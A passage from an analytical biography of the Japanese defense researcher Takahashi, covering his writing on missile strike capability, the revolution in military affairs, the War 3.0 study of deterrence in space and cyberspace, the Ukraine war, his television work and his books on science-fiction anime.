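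It is unclear whether Takahashi was among the experts the government consulted in 2022, but he may have contributed to the policy earlier. The 2013 guidelines, which he helped draft, were the first to promise a study of how Japan should deal with the "means of launching" ballistic missiles, a softer way of referring to strikes on missile bases. But the Liberal Democrats had been asking for such a study since 2009, so the promise may not have come from him.

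By 2026 Japan had only begun to acquire the capability. Around March of that year, the Self-Defense Forces started deploying missiles that can reach the Chinese coast, according to Kakihara and colleagues. China has more than 1,000 launchers for missiles that can reach Japan. The Japanese Communist Party newspaper Akahata opposed the deployments in an editorial, published in English by Japan Press Weekly as *Nationwide deployment of long-range missiles incompatible with Japan’s exclusively defense-oriented policy* (2025). Several of the former officials regarded the 2022 plans as a bare minimum, and the government is now revising all three documents.

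## Books, writing on technology and media commentary

Before he wrote about missile strikes, Takahashi studied the revolution in military affairs (RMA). American analysts debated the idea intensely after the 1991 Gulf War, when coalition forces used satellites, airborne radar and guided bombs to defeat a large Iraqi army with few losses of their own. Supporters expected victory to go to whichever side could find targets, share the information and strike fastest. They argued that armed forces would have to buy new equipment and reorganize around their networks, a process the Americans called "transformation".

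### The information revolution, 2002–2004

In 2002 Takahashi wrote a chapter on the Bush administration's plans for transformation, according to his old NIDS profile. Two more chapters followed in 2004. One, in Japanese, covered the RMA's effect on Japan's defense policy. The other, in English, covered Japanese views of the RMA and was subtitled "Toward a Defensive Information-Based Transformation". It appeared in *The Information Revolution in Military Affairs in Asia*, edited by Emily Goldman and Thomas Mahnken.

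The word "defensive" matters because the American version of the RMA was largely about attack, and Japan could not simply copy it under the exclusively defense-oriented policy. A defensive version would presumably use the same sensors and networks to watch the surrounding sea and air and to direct ships, aircraft and interceptors against an intruder. Missile defense is the obvious example, since radars have to pass data to interceptors within minutes. In March 2002, Takahashi also published an article on American missile defense in a "post-MAD era". MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive.

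By October 2005 he had moved beyond purely defensive uses and was arguing for a strike capability, which also depends on finding targets and sharing data quickly.

Twenty years later he returned to the RMA debate in the opening chapter of the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *War 3.0* (2024), a report on deterrence in space and cyberspace. He wrote that the Americans had prepared in the 1990s for large regular wars like the Gulf War, but then spent the 2000s and 2010s fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq. He thought this wrong forecast was one reason they struggled. He criticized the Americans' expectations about the kind of war they would fight, not the technology, and did not discuss his own early work.

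### Nuclear weapons and the missile race

Takahashi co-wrote his next books for specialists. Nippon.com lists him as co-author of *The End of Nuclear Neglect*, whose subtitle refers to a comeback of nuclear weapons. The "neglect" refers to the period after the Cold War, when great-power nuclear war seemed remote.

He also co-edited *The New Missile Arms Race and Japan's Defense*. The treaty banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers had ended in August 2019, leaving the United States and Russia free to build them. The title refers to an arms race already under way. Takahashi also treated the race as a fact in Commentary No. 140, when he played down the risk that Japanese strike weapons would start one.

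ISIC Japan also lists among his publications *China's Strategic Arsenal* (2021), edited by James Smith and Paul Bolt and published by Georgetown University Press. His chapter in the 2022 *East Asian Strategic Review* is the last of eight on NIDS's list of contributors. It was probably the chapter on Japan, which usually comes last in the review.

### War 3.0

In the 2021 and 2022 fiscal years, Takahashi chaired the nine-member study group behind *War 3.0*. The group included air force officers, academics and a retired deputy commander of Japan's northern air defense force who was working at Hitachi.

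In his chapter, Takahashi divided modern war into three periods. "War 1.0" lasted from the time of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who described war as a continuation of politics, to the end of the Cold War. States fought each other, and it was clear who belonged to the government, the army and the people. In "War 2.0", the fight against terrorist groups, one side was not a state, and it became harder to tell fighters from civilians and war from peace. "War 3.0" followed the return of great-power rivalry, which Takahashi dated to around 2010.

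He gave two reasons why this was not simply a return to War 1.0. First, diplomacy, information and economic pressure remained as important as before after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The two sides held ceasefire talks until early April, competed for support abroad, and fought over sanctions and energy supplies. Second, states were losing their monopoly on military power because their forces could no longer operate in space and cyberspace without private companies. He attributed both to globalization.

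The point about companies is stronger. SpaceX, for example, runs the Starlink satellites that Ukrainian units use to communicate, and it can decide where the service works. But blockades, propaganda and the search for allies were central to both world wars, so their importance in Ukraine is not new. Takahashi was mainly comparing Ukraine with the American interventions after the Cold War, in which non-military work largely meant rebuilding a country after the fighting. He also called the conflict, "in a sense", the first war between great powers in the age of globalization. That requires counting Ukraine as a great power, which he did because it had the second-strongest military of the former Soviet states.

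### Technology as a means

Takahashi does not think new technology changes what wars are about. His reasoning comes from *現代戦略論* ("Modern Strategy"), a book the National Diet Library dates to January 2023. In it he describes strategy as a combination of ends (what a state wants), ways (how it intends to get it) and means (what it will use). Strategies also come in layers, and a lower one has its own ends but serves as a means for the one above. In one heading he calls strategy the "art of priorities" (優先順位の芸術).

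In *War 3.0* he applied this to space and cyberspace. Nobody lives in either, so a state is unlikely to go to war to gain an orbit or part of a network. China wants Taiwan and Russia wants Ukraine, both inhabited territory. Satellites and hacking matter mostly because they make ordinary forces more effective or weaken the enemy's. He allowed that a lower-level strategy, such as one for cyber defense, could have its aims in cyberspace.

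He therefore objected to the common claim that attacks in space and cyberspace are especially hard to deter. People who make it, he wrote, usually have minor attacks in mind, such as jamming a satellite signal. Minor provocations are hard to deter anywhere. Chinese government ships keep entering the waters around the Senkaku Islands, and both China and South Korea have aimed fire-control radar at Japanese naval forces. (He put the Chinese case in 2016, probably a slip for the incident of January 2013.)

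Jun'ichi Fukuda, the foundation researcher who organized the group, took a different view in the next chapter. He argued that space and cyberspace favor the attacker because it is hard to see what is happening there, defense is difficult, attacks are cheap or kill few people, many kinds of actors are involved and there are few rules. He concluded that deterrence is therefore more likely to fail there.

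Takahashi is right that people often compare a minor cyberattack with a major conventional one. But his examples don't address Fukuda's point about visibility. A ship that aims its radar at another is usually easy to identify, while a hacker may not be, and it is hard to threaten an attacker whose identity is in doubt.

### The coast guard's weakness

Takahashi expected space and cyberspace to make the most difference in the gray zone, because a challenger can use them to attack without breaking anything. Coast guards and police, not armed forces, deal with the early stages of a gray-zone confrontation. If foreign agents disguised as fishermen landed on a Japanese island, for instance, Japan would find it difficult to send in the military under its right of self-defense. The coast guard would be both enforcing Japanese law and defending Japanese sovereignty.

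It is poorly prepared for the second job. Law enforcement agencies normally deal with criminals, who lack a state's ability to jam satellites on a large scale. If China jammed GPS around the Senkakus, Japanese patrol ships would have trouble determining their position and telling whether a Chinese vessel had entered territorial waters. Jamming their satellite links could also cut them off from Tokyo just when the government wanted to control their every move. Takahashi called for a much greater effort to protect these agencies against jamming and hacking. In 2014 he had called for stronger police agencies only in general terms.

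The group also ran a scenario game about a gray-zone crisis in the East China Sea. In the game, attacks through space and cyberspace on law enforcement had a very large effect, and at one point the crisis suddenly escalated.

Takahashi hypothesized that the jump was sudden because an attacker would save destructive cyberattacks for the moment of a decisive conventional move, so cyber and conventional escalation would happen together. A challenger that is winning against the coast guard has good reason to avoid such attacks, because they might bring in the other side's military. Malware is also hard to use twice, since defenders find and remove it. The game is weak support for this hypothesis. Games are good at showing what players believe would happen, and these players may well have shared the organizers' assumptions.

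The evidence from Ukraine is better but mixed. About an hour before the invasion on 24 February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. This matches the timing Takahashi described, but he wrote after the event. Russian hackers had also cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 and December 2016, and no major offensive accompanied either attack. These were not pure gray-zone cases, because there was already fighting in eastern Ukraine, but they show that attackers don't always wait for a major offensive before using cyberattacks.

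### Judgments on the war in Ukraine

Takahashi edited *ウクライナ戦争はなぜ終わらないのか* ("Why Won't the Ukraine War End?"), subtitled "Total war in the digital age". The paperback of about 250 pages came out on 20 June 2023, according to a contributor's Sasakawa Peace Foundation profile. It grew out of the same circle as *War 3.0*. The National Diet Library's record lists chapters by three members of the study group: Takahashi on why the war began, Fukuda on the failure of deterrence and its lessons for Taiwan, and Yasuhito Fukushima of NIDS on space.

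Fukuda's chapter drew on the stability-instability paradox, the idea that if two nuclear powers are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, one of them may feel safer starting a smaller conflict. Fukuda later summarized the argument in *War 3.0*, writing that as long as the United States was determined to avoid nuclear war with Russia, Russia could attack Ukraine without much fear of one.

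The question in the book's title proved apt. Ukraine had begun a major counteroffensive earlier that month, and many of its supporters hoped for a breakthrough that would shorten the war. The offensive failed, and the fighting was still going on two years later. This is only modest evidence of foresight, since the war was already in its second year and publishers often have a say in titles.

Takahashi wrote in March 2024 that non-military tools remain important in wartime, and this view has also held up. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push it toward negotiations. In October it sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies. Neither step ended the war, but the Ukrainian and Russian governments had to take such pressure seriously while the fighting continued.

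He was less careful about Taiwan. In *War 3.0* he warned that nobody could predict what form future conflicts would take, then wrote that a war over Taiwan or Korea would be a large regular war. An invasion probably would be, but China sent coast guard ships around Taiwan during a military exercise in October 2024, which suggests that it might try a blockade that looks like law enforcement. Takahashi's analysis of the Senkakus would be a better guide to such a crisis than the war in Ukraine.

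### Television and books for general readers

The publisher of *日本人が知っておくべき自衛隊と国防のこと* ("What Japanese People Should Know about the Self-Defense Forces and National Defense") described Takahashi as familiar to viewers of Japanese news programs and daytime talk shows. The National Diet Library dates the book to July 2023. It was his third in seven months, and the invasion of Ukraine had probably created much of the demand.

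A ministry researcher on television is in an awkward position because viewers may take his opinion for the ministry's own or suspect him of selling its policies, even though NIDS researchers publish their personal views. His job title is also part of his appeal as a guest. In Takahashi's defense, he had been willing to list the faults of guidelines he helped to write, which a spokesman would not normally do. Viewers also benefit from hearing someone who has worked on defense planning. However, Sentaku's report on Takayuki Igarashi's Taiwan book suggested that the freedom to comment may not be secure.

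### Anime and artificial intelligence

Takahashi is also a fan of science-fiction anime. His *SFアニメと戦争* ("SF Anime and War") came out on 10 September 2024 and includes a conversation with Yoshiyuki Tomino, the creator of *Mobile Suit Gundam*. According to the publisher's description, translated in *SF anime and war book report* on a fan site, most Japanese have never experienced war, and many may picture it through anime. The book compares wars in anime with real ones and discusses their weapons and international politics.

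In a blog post from the same month, also translated there, Takahashi explained that more realistic battles had helped make Japanese science-fiction anime popular. He traced the change to *Space Battleship Yamato*, with its large numbers of mass-produced weapons. One of his favorite battles is the one at Saturn in *Yamato 2*, partly because of its planning. Earth's forces make a surprise attack on the enemy's aircraft carriers, forcing the enemy into a battle between fleets. He wrote that he still watches it over and over.

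He discussed similar subjects in *ゴジラvs.自衛隊 アニメの「戦争論」* ("Godzilla vs. the Self-Defense Forces", January 2025) with Yu Koizumi, a University of Tokyo specialist on the Russian military, and Hiroyuki Ota. One question in the book is whether the multi-deck carriers in *Yamato* work like the Japanese navy's *Akagi* did when it had three flight decks.

Takahashi's views on artificial intelligence and unmanned weapons are much less clear than his views on missiles. The fifth chapter of *SF Anime and War* is about AI as it appears in anime. His chapter in *War 3.0* mentions neither AI nor drones. Another member of the group, Kazuo Tokito, brought up AI in the chapter on cyberspace and thought it could favor either side. The NIDS staff list of August 2026 lists AI as a specialty for two of Takahashi's colleagues but not for him.
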